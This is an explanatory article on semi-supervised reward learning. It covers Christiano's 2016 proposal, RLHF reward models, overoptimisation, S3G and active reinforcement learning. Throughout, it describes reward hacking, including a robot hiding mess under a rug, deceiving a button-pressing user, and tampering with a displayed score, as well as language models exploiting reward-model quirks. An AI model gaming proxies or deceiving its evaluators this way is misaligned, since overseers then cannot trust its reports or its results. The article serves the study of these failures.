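# Semi-supervised reward learning: the 2016 proposal and the later methods that save human labels

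## Rewards, labels and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In the textbook version, the score arrives after every action and takes no effort to obtain. For many tasks, though, the only score anyone would trust is a person's considered judgement, and people have time to judge only a small part of what the program does. Semi-supervised reward learning methods learn from those few judgements together with a much larger amount of unjudged behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in an essay in May 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed it a month later.

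The 2016 proposal uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot is the *agent*. At each moment it is in some *state* (where it stands, what its camera shows) and picks an *action*, such as driving forward or lifting a cup. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. One evening's cleaning is an *episode*. The goal of training is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training consists of running many episodes and making the actions that led to high reward more probable.

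In the example of Amodei and colleagues, the designers want something like the user's happiness after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Such an inspection would catch a robot that threw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers. This judgement is the *true reward*, which is reliable but slow to obtain. If training takes 10,000 episodes and each inspection takes three hours, one training run requires 30,000 hours of inspection, or about fifteen years of full-time work. Some rewards are hard to measure regardless of the effort spent. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* mentions rewards that depend on the unknown positions of objects or on the user's emotional state.

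Designers therefore use a *proxy*, a signal that is easy to measure and usually tracks the true reward. For a cleaning robot, the proxy might be whether the user seems happy on walking in, or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well on both measures without removing the mess.

### Sparse rewards and sparsely observed rewards

The word "sparse" covers two different situations here, and it is easy to mix them up.

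Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the moment the whole office is clean and 0 at every other moment. This is a *sparse reward*. The robot sees its reward at every step, but it is nearly always zero. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparse rewards formally. It treats the task as a graph whose edges are the possible moves between states, and takes the fraction of edges that have a reward above the base reward (typically zero). The task has sparse rewards if that fraction is above zero and far below one.

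When such tasks are hard, the difficulty is exploration. A robot that starts with random movements will almost never clean a whole office by luck, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that wander for long periods without any signal, or get stuck in familiar behaviour that earns nothing. Having a supervisor report the reward at every step would not help, because the supervisor would record the same zeros. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* argues, however, that sparsity is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is.

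When a reward is *sparsely observed*, every evening's work has a value, but the robot learns only some of the values. The cleaning might deserve a 3 on Monday, an 8 on Tuesday and a 5 on Wednesday, but if the owner inspects only on Tuesday, the robot learns only the 8. The rewards for Monday and Wednesday are missing, not zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks missing rewards with the symbol ⊥ and distinguishes them from sparse rewards, which the agent can always observe but which rarely take informative non-zero values.

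How a learner treats missing scores affects what it learns. If the owner inspects a random fifth of all evenings, filling in the rest with zeros shrinks every policy's average score by the same factor. The ranking of policies stays the same, though learning becomes slow and noisy. If she inspects only the meeting rooms and her scores are positive, filling in zeros elsewhere favours a robot that spends the whole night in those rooms.

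Common phrasing makes it easy to confuse sparse rewards with hidden ones. *DISCOVER* (2025) describes sparse-reward problems as those where "a reward is only observed once the task is completed". No reward exists in these tasks before completion, but the word "observed" can suggest that one exists and is hidden until then. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always observes its reward, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, so it has no ready term for cases where the agent doesn't.

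A robot whose camera cannot see behind the sofa has an incomplete view of the *state*, a problem that reinforcement learning has long modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this from the case in which the agent may not observe the reward. A robot could see every room perfectly and still not know how the owner would score them.

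Semi-supervised reward learning deals with sparsely observed rewards, where many rewards go unrecorded. A task can also have sparse rewards, which the agent rarely earns. Better exploration can help the agent find those rewards, but it doesn't supply the missing observations.

### Kinds of learning from labels

Each inspection by the owner produces a *label*, a piece of information about the true reward. The label may be a score, a comparison between two evenings or, in other tasks, a correct answer.

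*Supervised learning* fits a model to examples that all have labels, such as 500 photographs of offices, each with the owner's score. *Semi-supervised learning* also uses unlabeled examples, such as 50,000 more photographs that nobody scored. These can help because they show which offices resemble one another. If a photograph with a high score closely resembles many unscored ones, those probably deserve a high score too. This inference goes wrong when two offices look alike but deserve different scores, as when one has a clean floor and the other has dirt under the rug.

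A common way to use the unscored photographs is to train a model on the 500 real labels, use it to score the other 50,000, and keep the scores with the highest confidence. These scores are called *pseudo-labels*. A second round of training uses the real labels and the pseudo-labels together, as if the owner had supplied them all. The risk is that a confident mistake in the first round becomes training data in the second.

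*Active learning* lets the learner choose which examples get labelled. If the owner inspected on random evenings, most inspections would fall on ordinary ones that the model can already score. An active learner would ask about the evening when a plant fell over. A system can also request a few well-chosen labels and guess the rest.

### Reward models and RLHF

A *reward model* is a model trained on labels to predict the reward of behaviour nobody has judged. It can give the agent a predicted reward on every episode, so a person doesn't have to judge each one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard part of training for chatbots, the reward model replaces the environment's reward entirely. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the chatbot's whole response, and an episode is normally a single prompt and its response.

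The labels in RLHF are mostly comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains the choice by the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But a comparison is not a number, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Give each response a score r. Then

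P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Scores of 101 and 100 give 0.73 again, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that comparison data can determine only differences in reward.

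Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if the person picks B. An unlikely choice therefore moves the two scores toward each other, and eventually past each other, more strongly than a likely choice moves them apart.

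The full RLHF pipeline has three stages. Lambert illustrates them with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern:

1. Fine-tune a language model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text.
2. Collect human comparisons of its responses, on some 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and fit the reward model to them.
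3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring each response.

The method saves labels in the third stage because no person needs to read the responses. The policy can also start to exploit the reward model's errors in this stage.

To limit this, RLHF normally includes a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response that the new policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The average of these logarithms is the divergence, and it is zero when the two are identical. The training objective becomes

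expected reward − β × KL(new policy, starting model)

where β sets how strict the penalty is.

A simple example shows the tradeoff between reward and penalty. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its penalty is zero. A policy that gives the better response 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and a divergence of about 0.37, so with β = 1 its net score is 0.53, only slightly better than the starting model's. The policy with the best net score, about 0.62, gives the better response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty is largest for responses that the starting model would almost never have produced, and those are often unlike anything the human raters saw.

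### When the reward model is wrong

*Overoptimisation* means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while the true reward falls. Typically both rise at first. Lambert describes two forms in language models: long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare words that score well because of a quirk in the reward model. He distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, but that score is the wrong target.

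Lambert also reproduces an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the training reward model's score no longer raised the held-out model's score. If anything, this test is lenient, because both reward models learned from the same kind of human judgement and the test would miss a flaw in the raters' taste that appeared in both. Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation. The KL penalty slows it down, and later methods try to measure the reward model's uncertainty and act on it.

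A reward model can be unsure for two reasons. One is a lack of data, which statisticians call *epistemic* uncertainty. If the model has never seen a photograph of a storage room, its score for one is a guess, and a few dozen labelled storage rooms would fix that. The other is noise, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. If half of all supervisors like papers in neat piles on the desk and the other half want the desk bare, the model can learn this split very precisely and still predict the next supervisor's verdict no better than chance. With ten labels, the estimated share of supervisors who like the piles has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With a thousand, it is under 2, and more labels of the same kind would barely help.

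A single reward model may predict a preference of 0.5 either because people disagree or because it has learned too little to predict which option they prefer. An active learner that always requests labels for the examples nearest 0.5 may therefore use its whole labeling budget on examples people disagree about, such as desks with neat piles.

Human feedback has a lot of this kind of noise. Liu and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and varying from one annotator to the next.

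### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, with some above $10 per prompt. An AI label, a comparison made by a language model instead of a person, costs less than a cent. His example is GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since surpassed. At those rates, 33,000 labels cost at least $33,000 from people and less than $330 from a model.

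Total costs are higher in practice. Lambert describes a purchase of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as a small contract. Labels also become less useful as models change, because comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A new family of models therefore needs new labels.

A dollar pays for a fairly quick comparison, but the cleaning robot's designers wanted a few hours of close inspection. At $30 an hour, a three-hour inspection costs $90. Compared with such an inspection, an ordinary preference label is already a proxy, though a better one than visible dirt.

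AI labels cost under a cent each, much less than human labels, but the two are not interchangeable. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out much of the noise in human labels but does not reduce the bias in AI labels.

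## What the 2016 papers proposed

Christiano published his essay on 6 May 2016 and also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a footnote to the paper's fifth section, Amodei and colleagues write that the section draws heavily on the essay. The two texts therefore amount to one proposal rather than the same idea reached independently by two groups.

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, such as a reward for moving a box with no penalty for breaking a vase in the way. A machine with the right objective may do damage while it is still learning. Their fifth section, on *scalable oversight*, deals with a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, but has no practical way to check often. The machine then has to extrapolate from a few checks, and may do so badly. In *Concrete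 AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Christiano and Greg Brockman asked whether agents can efficiently achieve goals for which feedback is very expensive.

Amodei explained the idea more simply in a podcast interview that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). The cleaning robot could always do the right thing by asking everyone in the building about every object it finds, but nobody would buy it because answering its questions would take as much effort as cleaning. Amodei wanted a robot that asks the first couple of times, learns what sort of thing people keep, and predicts the answer from then on. The drawback is that it might throw away something the owner wanted.

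### Labelled and unlabelled episodes

Christiano proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* as a framework for this problem. The agent sees its reward in *labelled* episodes but not in *unlabelled* ones. If the robot works N evenings and the owner inspects F of them, the robot has N records of what it did and F scores. Its performance is still the average true reward over all N evenings. If only the inspected evenings counted, a robot that could recognise them in advance could do very well by cleaning only then.

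The agent may receive labels on a random subset of episodes, or it may request them. Amodei and colleagues also allow labels on single timesteps and arrangements in between. They consider the version with requests the most interesting. In that version, the agent has to limit both its requests and its total training time.

The robot's ability to request labels matters most for rare events. Suppose a stray phone turns up on one evening in 200, and the robot works 10,000 evenings with a budget of 200 labels. About 50 of those evenings involve a phone. If the owner inspects 200 evenings at random, she will see one phone evening on average, and there is a 36% chance that she sees none. If the robot chooses which evenings she inspects, it could use 20 labels on phone evenings and still have 180 left.

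Christiano described a similar case to the Future of Life Institute, which had funded his research. In the profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, he imagines a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder. The phone has done nothing like this before and cannot determine whether it was a good idea, so it sends a transcript to an evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about the interruption. The phone then uses the answer to decide when to interrupt in the future.

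The obvious baseline for this setting is to throw away the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. This works but is slow, because if one episode in ten has a label, the agent needs ten times as many episodes to see the same number of rewards. It also saves no labels, since the algorithm needs as many as before. Amodei and colleagues aimed for an agent that learns almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

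### Counting episodes and labels together

Christiano suggested scoring a method by a single cost,

N + 1000F

where N is the number of episodes and F is the number that have labels. Each label therefore counts as much as 1,000 episodes. Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs 10,000 labelled episodes to learn to clean well, and a hypothetical semi-supervised method reaches the same standard with 40,000 episodes and 200 labels:

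| Method | Episodes (N) | Labels (F) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every episode | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 |
| Label a random 10%, ignore the rest | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Learn from every episode, request 200 labels | 40,000 | 200 | 240,000 |

The semi-supervised method needs four times as many episodes as full labelling but costs about a fortieth as much. If each inspection takes three hours, the owner has to work full-time for fifteen weeks instead of fifteen years.

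The weight of 1,000 is a convention, and the right figure depends on the task. With a weight of w instead, the two methods have equal totals when 10,000 + 10,000w = 40,000 + 200w, so w is about 3. If an inspection counts for less than about three evenings of running the robot, inspecting every evening gives the lower total. A real robot may be closer to that point than a simulated one, because extra evenings wear out its brushes, while extra simulated episodes use only computing time.

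### Why this was a safety proposal

Christiano cared about this setting for a reason other than saving money. He explained it with the example of a user who presses a button when the agent has done well.

In the usual design, the button presses are the reward. An agent trained to maximize them benefits from anything that makes the user press more often, including deception. Christiano wanted to treat the presses as evidence about what is good, and to define what is good by a much more careful judgement made on a small share of episodes.

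Suppose half of all evenings go well, and that a user who sees the office as it really is presses the button after 90% of the good evenings and 20% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an evening went well, given a press, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug on the bad evenings, the user presses the button after 90% of those as well. The share of evenings that end with a press rises from 55% to 90%, which is a large gain for a robot that maximizes presses. But the probability that an evening went well, given a press, drops to 0.5, the same as before any press. The trick therefore improves nothing for a robot that maximizes the true reward, and it destroys a useful signal.

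Amodei and colleagues add that an agent in this position benefits from as much easily obtained feedback as it can get about whether the careful judgement would approve, so the setup "may incentivize communication and transparency". The "may" is fair because information helps an agent only if the agent will use it later. An agent about to be scrapped has little reason to keep the signal accurate. It also has no reason to corrupt the signal, which is probably more important for safety.

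The argument assumes that a reliable judgement exists and that the only difficulty is the resources it takes. If the robot could also fool the three-hour inspection, it would be rewarded for deceiving the inspector, just as it was for deceiving the button-presser. Christiano admitted that designing a reliable judgement is hard even with unlimited resources.

Christiano explained in Kumar's profile that a weak chess player can understand a stronger player's move by spending hours on the alternatives, and that an evaluator could likewise spend several hours on a decision that a machine made in one second. Extra time isn't always enough, because someone who hasn't mastered chess may criticise a computer's move and later discover that the computer was right. For machines that outperform people at nearly everything, Christiano proposed that evaluators get help from other AI systems, with a less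 capable system doing most of the checking of a more capable one.

That plan makes labels even scarcer. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) sketched a procedure in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. If the expert and agent together judge the next agent, each judgement takes both human and machine time, so the next agent is likely to get only a few. The slides still list semi-supervised learning under "many problems to solve".

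### Learning which proxies to trust

The button is a proxy for the reward, so an agent that uses it as evidence needs to know how reliable it is. Amodei and colleagues call it an important subtask for the agent to identify proxies that predict the reward and learn the conditions under which they do.

The cleaning robot, for example, could learn that asking someone "is the room clean?" gives nearly the same answer as a detailed evaluation with much less effort. Later it could learn that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and usually agrees with the person's answer. By then it can judge its own work on most evenings and needs a detailed evaluation only occasionally.

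Learning when the correlation holds is harder than learning the correlation itself. For example, an inspector might score 40 evenings on which the robot left no visible dirt. On 30 of them the rug stayed in place, and the inspector gave a high score every time. On the other 10 the robot had lifted the rug, and the inspector gave a high score only once. A model that used only the floor's appearance would estimate a 78% chance of a high score whenever the floor looked clean. A model that also used the rug would estimate 100% when it had stayed in place and 10% when the robot had lifted it.

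Amodei and colleagues say that a semi-supervised agent would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because this breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. This holds if the agent already understands the link. But if all 40 of its inspections fell on evenings when the rug was undisturbed, the agent has no evidence that hiding a mess breaks it. Its reward model would predict a high score for the hidden mess, and training against that model would reinforce the hiding. The safety benefit therefore depends on which episodes get labels, and an agent that finds a new trick needs to request a label for it before training entrenches it.

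### Four ways to use an unlabelled episode

Amodei and colleagues list four approaches, each in a sentence or two and without an algorithm.

*Supervised reward learning* trains a reward model on the labelled episodes to estimate the reward for each timestep or for a whole episode. The agent then learns from both the real scores and the model's estimates for the unlabelled episodes. Estimates are less certain than real scores, so they should have less influence. One way to do this is to give them less weight in a policy gradient, a method that makes an episode's actions more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average. If the baseline is 5, an inspected evening with a score of 8 gets full weight and pushes the policy by 8 − 5 = 3 units. An uninspected evening with a predicted score of 9 and a weight of 0.25 pushes it by only 0.25 × (9 − 5) = 1 unit.

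The weighting protects the agent only from errors in predictions that the model marks as uncertain, so it doesn't help with a confident mistake, such as a score of 9 for the mess under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was very feasible because many reinforcement learning methods already train similar models. For example, a policy gradient method with a good baseline trains a model to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. They also cited a precedent from robotics, *Active Reward Learning* (2014) by Christian Daniel and colleagues, which used direct human feedback as the reward.

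*Semi-supervised or active reward learning* improves the reward model itself, either by also training it on the unlabelled episodes or by letting the agent choose which labels to request. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn to spot "salient" events and ask for their rewards.

*Unsupervised value iteration* uses unlabelled episodes to learn where actions lead. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and improve it with a Bellman update:

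Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state. Suppose labelled evenings have taught the robot that being in the kitchen is worth 10, because the kitchen has a lot to clean. On an unlabelled evening, it finds that a door behind the copier leads to the kitchen. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the doorway itself, the robot learns that going through the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though it saw no reward that evening.

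The update still contains r, though, which is unknown on an unlabelled step. The doorway example assumed it was zero. In general the agent would have to take r from a reward model or from earlier labels for the same action, so this approach seems to need one of the others alongside it. Amodei and colleagues don't discuss how to obtain r on unlabelled steps.

*Unsupervised model learning* applies to agents that plan ahead with a learned model of their surroundings. To learn what happens when it pushes a full bucket, the robot needs only the state before, the action and the state after. The bucket spills the same way whether or not anyone inspects the office, so the robot can learn from all 40,000 evenings, not just the 200 labelled ones. It still needs the labels to learn how much the owner minds a wet carpet.

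### Distant supervision and hierarchical agents

The same section describes two other routes to scalable oversight that do not depend on labelling a few episodes exactly.

*Distant supervision* replaces exact judgements of single decisions with facts about many decisions at once, or with noisy hints. Amodei and colleagues take their examples from language processing. A user may supply a statistic about a whole collection of text, for instance that a sentence contains at least one noun on average, and training then favours models whose output fits it. With DeepDive, a system for extracting facts from documents, users write rules that each produce many weak labels. Another method extrapolates more general patterns from a few labelling rules that cover only a small share of cases. For the cleaning robot, a rule might be that anything with a screen probably belongs to someone. Such a rule takes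 a minute to write and applies to thousands of objects, but it mislabels some of them, such as a broken monitor that everyone wants thrown away.

These methods usually assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source. An agent breaks that assumption because its behaviour determines what it encounters next. For example, the owner might report that 90% of evenings with a clear floor were good ones, and that figure could be accurate until the robot learns to hide mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues note this difficulty and present distant supervision as a complement to semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

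*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* splits the agent into levels. A top-level agent gives broad instructions, such as "clean the kitchen", to sub-agents, which may give narrower instructions to their own sub-agents. Each level rewards the one below for carrying out its instructions. An evening might contain 5,000 movements but only ten top-level instructions, so the top-level agent has to work out how ten decisions, rather than 5,000, affected the owner's single score. The sub-agents receive frequent rewards that no person has to supply.

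These internal rewards are proxies too. A sub-agent could satisfy "clear the floor" by piling everything on the desks. Amodei and colleagues say in a footnote that the top-level agent may have the same trouble with its sub-agents that people have with it.

### The proposed experiments

Amodei and colleagues set out a series of experiments of increasing difficulty, without reporting results for any of them.

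The simplest proposed experiment uses standard control problems such as cartpole, where the agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. The agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, and the experiment tests whether it can learn nearly as quickly as an agent that sees every reward. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", success is expected because the reward in these problems is so simple. Cartpole usually gives one point for each timestep that the pole stays up, so an agent that has worked this out can score an unlabelled episode by counting its steps. Passing this test would show that an agent can use unlabelled episodes, but not that it can predict subtle judgements.

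Their other suggestion at this level, swinging a pendulum up to vertical, is only a little harder. *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, a personal web page about the version in OpenAI Gym (a library of test tasks for reinforcement learning), gives the reward as

−(θ² + 0.1 × θ̇² + 0.001 × u²)

where θ is the angle from vertical, θ̇ is the speed of rotation and u is the force applied. If a learner knew the form of this equation and not its three coefficients, three well-chosen labels would be enough to find them.

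Some work on these tasks seems to have begun early. In the June announcement, Christiano and Brockman wrote that some of the paper's problems were already being added to Gym. The same web page lists a Gym task named SemiSupervisedPendulumRandom-v0, but the code printed there is for an ordinary pendulum that returns a reward at every step, so it doesn't show how the task hid the reward.

Atari video games come next. The agent would receive a small number of direct reward signals and otherwise rely on the score shown on the screen. The screen score is a proxy, and the agent has to discover that those few digits predict its reward. Amodei and colleagues then vary the game to bring in other safety problems:

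- The agent can alter the displayed score without changing the real one. This is the rug again, in a form that researchers can measure, since they can see both scores. A related test in the section on reward hacking is the "delusion box", an environment in which standard agents distort their own perceptions to make their reward look high.
- The score becomes visible only after a special action, such as pausing the game. Checking the proxy then costs the agent something, as it does when a robot has to stop work to ask a question.
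- The agent has to learn a chain of rougher and rougher approximations, for example that certain sounds go with gaining points and others with losing them.
- The screen shows no score at all, and the agent learns from a handful of requests, such as how many points it earned when an enemy ship blew up and how many for a bigger ship.

The last variant tests most clearly whether labels are chosen well. In Space Invaders, a few questions about exploding ships might reveal almost the whole reward structure, while the same number about random frames would mostly return rewards of zero.

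After the Atari experiments, Amodei and colleagues wanted a task with a much more complex reward, preferably in the real world, and suggested robot locomotion or industrial control. If the agent needed few enough labels, a person could supply them directly. This would be the first experiment in the series to use human judgement as the true reward. In the games, a program computes the real score and withholds it, so the experimenters don't have to question whether the true reward is reliable.

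### Six features of the proposal

A later method may share some parts of the 2016 proposal and lack others. The main parts are these:

1. A reliable true reward exists, and the learner rarely sees it. This is part of the definition of the problem.
2. The learner makes use of its unlabelled experience. This is also part of the definition, since a learner that ignores that experience is only the baseline.
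3. The learner may choose which labels to request. This is a variant, and the problem remains with random labels.
4. The learner works out which proxies predict the true reward and when they fail. Amodei and colleagues name this as a subtask.
5. The learner can tamper with a proxy, as in the game with the alterable score. This is a proposed extension.
6. Success means high true reward over all episodes, with both labels and episodes counted as costs. This completes the definition.

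## Agents that see the reward only in some settings or at a price

By the end of 2016, two groups had written algorithms for agents that see only some of their rewards. A third line of work began at the University of Alberta in 2024. All three keep the numerical reward of standard reinforcement learning, and the only change is when the agent can see it.

### Rewards in some environments only

Chelsea Finn and four colleagues at Berkeley wrote *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* in December 2016. They consider a family of environments that share one reward function but differ in other respects, such as the weight of a robot's arm. The agent can act in all of the environments but sees its reward only in some, which are called labelled. The labelled and unlabelled environments come from the same probability distribution, and the goal is a policy that earns a high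 expected reward across the whole distribution. Their example is a self-driving car that gets rewards on closed courses but not on highways or city streets.

In the problem Finn and colleagues study, the agent can have as much experience as it likes in the labelled environments, but it has to generalise to environments without labels. For the cleaning robot, this would mean that one office had sensors that scored every evening's work without the owner's help, and no other office had any. The robot could practise in that office for 10,000 evenings and still not know what to do with a spiral staircase in another. In Christiano's 2016 proposal, the difficulty was instead the owner's time, because the owner could inspect any evening's work but each inspection took three hours.

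Their algorithm, *semi-supervised skill generalization* (S3G), works as follows:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning in the labelled environments, with a bonus for varied behaviour.
2. Record runs of this policy and treat them as demonstrations of how to do the task.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled environments and record what it does.
4. Adjust a reward model so that the demonstrations score highly compared with the other recorded runs.
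5. Train the second policy against the reward model, then go back to step 3.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour. The demonstrations normally come from a human expert, but in S3G they come from the agent's own successful behaviour in the settings where it could see its reward.

The bonus in step 1 matters for the mathematics of step 4. With it, the best policy produces a run τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the run's total reward, so a run that earns 2 more is about 7.4 times as probable. Step 4 assumes that the demonstrations came from such a policy and looks for the reward model R̃ that makes them most probable:

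log P(τ) = R̃(τ) − log Z

Z is the sum of exp(R̃) over all possible runs. Nobody can compute that sum for a robot with continuous movements, so S3G estimates it from the runs produced by both policies. The R̃(τ) term raises the scores of the demonstrations, and the log Z term lowers the scores of the agent's other runs. With one demonstration and one other run, weighted equally, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, as if someone had compared the two runs and picked the demonstration.

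Step 4 does not use the reward labels directly. The labels affect the first policy, and the reward model learns only from what that policy did.

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated control tasks against three alternatives. The first was the policy from step 1 with no further training. The second, *reward regression*, fitted a reward model to the labels by supervised learning and then trained a policy against it in the unlabelled environments. The third was an "oracle" that received the true reward everywhere. The table gives success rates over a wide range of conditions, both labelled and unlabelled.

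| Task | Labelled → unlabelled | Labelled only | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Height 0.2 → 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | Arm mass up to 70 → up to 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| The same, with the target shown in an image | Narrow → wide range of targets | 69% | Below 92% | 92% | 100% |
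| Jump a wall with a cheetah-like robot | 0.2 m → 0.5 m | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G did better than the labelled-only policy on every task, so the unlabelled experience helped. The comparison with reward regression is harder to interpret. Finn and colleagues explain that regression might fail because a model fitted to states in the labelled environments can be wrong about the different states that turn up elsewhere, whereas S3G keeps refitting its model to those states. But on the obstacle task, even the oracle, which trains on the true reward, succeeded only 36% of the time. The true reward was evidently hard to learn from there, perhaps because it gave too little credit for partial progress, and a perfect regression model would have had the same problem. Some of S3G's lead on this task probably comes from a reward that is easier to learn from, rather than more accurate. The figures for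 the three tasks without images are also averages over only three random seeds.

The tasks also depart from the definition, under which labelled and unlabelled environments should come from the same distribution. In the jumping task, every labelled wall is 0.2 metres high and every unlabelled one is 0.5 metres. This makes the test harder than the definition requires, which counts in S3G's favour.

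None of this saves labels. On the jumping task, S3G used 600 labelled trials and 1,400 unlabelled ones. Christiano's formula gives a total of 2,000 + 1,000 × 600 = 602,000, compared with 600,600 for the labelled trials alone. The unlabelled trials let the robot clear higher walls.

### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which dates from a 2016 workshop, studies an agent that chooses an action at each timestep and decides whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward incurs a *query cost* c > 0. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, including the rewards it never saw, minus its total query costs. One motivating example is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them takes expensive medical tests.

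To simplify the problem, Krueger and colleagues assume that the answer to a query arrives at once and that the agent can ask only about what it is doing now. The cleaning robot could not wait until the end of the week to ask the owner about Tuesday's work. A person would have to be on call the whole time, which they acknowledge is costly in itself.

The central question is how much a query is worth in the long run. This is hard to answer even in a *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, where the state never changes. The agent picks one of K options ("arms") in each of n rounds, and each arm has its own unknown average reward.

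Suppose the cleaning robot has two routines. It knows that the old one would satisfy the owner on 60% of evenings. The new one could have any success rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely, so its expected rate is 50%. Each evening the owner is satisfied adds 1 to the robot's total, and each inspection subtracts c = 2. Without inspections, the robot should stick with the old routine.

If the robot tries the new routine once and pays for an inspection, there is a 50% chance that the owner is satisfied. If so, the estimate for the new routine rises to 2/3, by a standard result for this kind of prior, and the robot should switch. It gains 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.067, on each remaining evening. If the owner is dissatisfied, the robot goes back to the old routine. The expected gain is therefore about 0.033 per remaining evening. The inspection costs 2, and using a routine that looked slightly worse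 loses another 0.1, so the trial is worthwhile if more than 63 evenings remain.

Now suppose the old routine satisfies the owner 70% of the time. One success would raise the estimate for the new routine to only 67%, which isn't enough to make the robot switch, so a single inspection is worth nothing, however many evenings remain. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 75%. A robot that plans to inspect a second time only if the first inspection goes well gains an expected 0.05/3, or about 0.017, per later evening. Over 1,000 later evenings, the expected gain is about 16.7. Subtracting the plan's expected cost of about 3.2 leaves about 13.5.

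An agent that values queries one at a time would miss this and stop asking too early. To calculate the value exactly, it would have to plan for every possible record of successes and failures on every arm. With K arms and n rounds, there are on the order of n^(2K) such records. For 10,000 rounds, that is 10^16 with two arms and 10^48 with six.

The best strategy is to query the reward for some number of rounds and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query learns nothing about rewards in that round, so in the next round it faces the same decision with less time left to use what a query would reveal.

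Charging the agent a penalty c for each observation of the reward also makes it lose much more when two arms are close. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. Here each observation also loses c, so the total is about c/Δ². With a difference of 0.01, the total is about 100 in the ordinary case and 10,000 × c with the penalty. In the worst case, the total loss over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/2) is 1,000.

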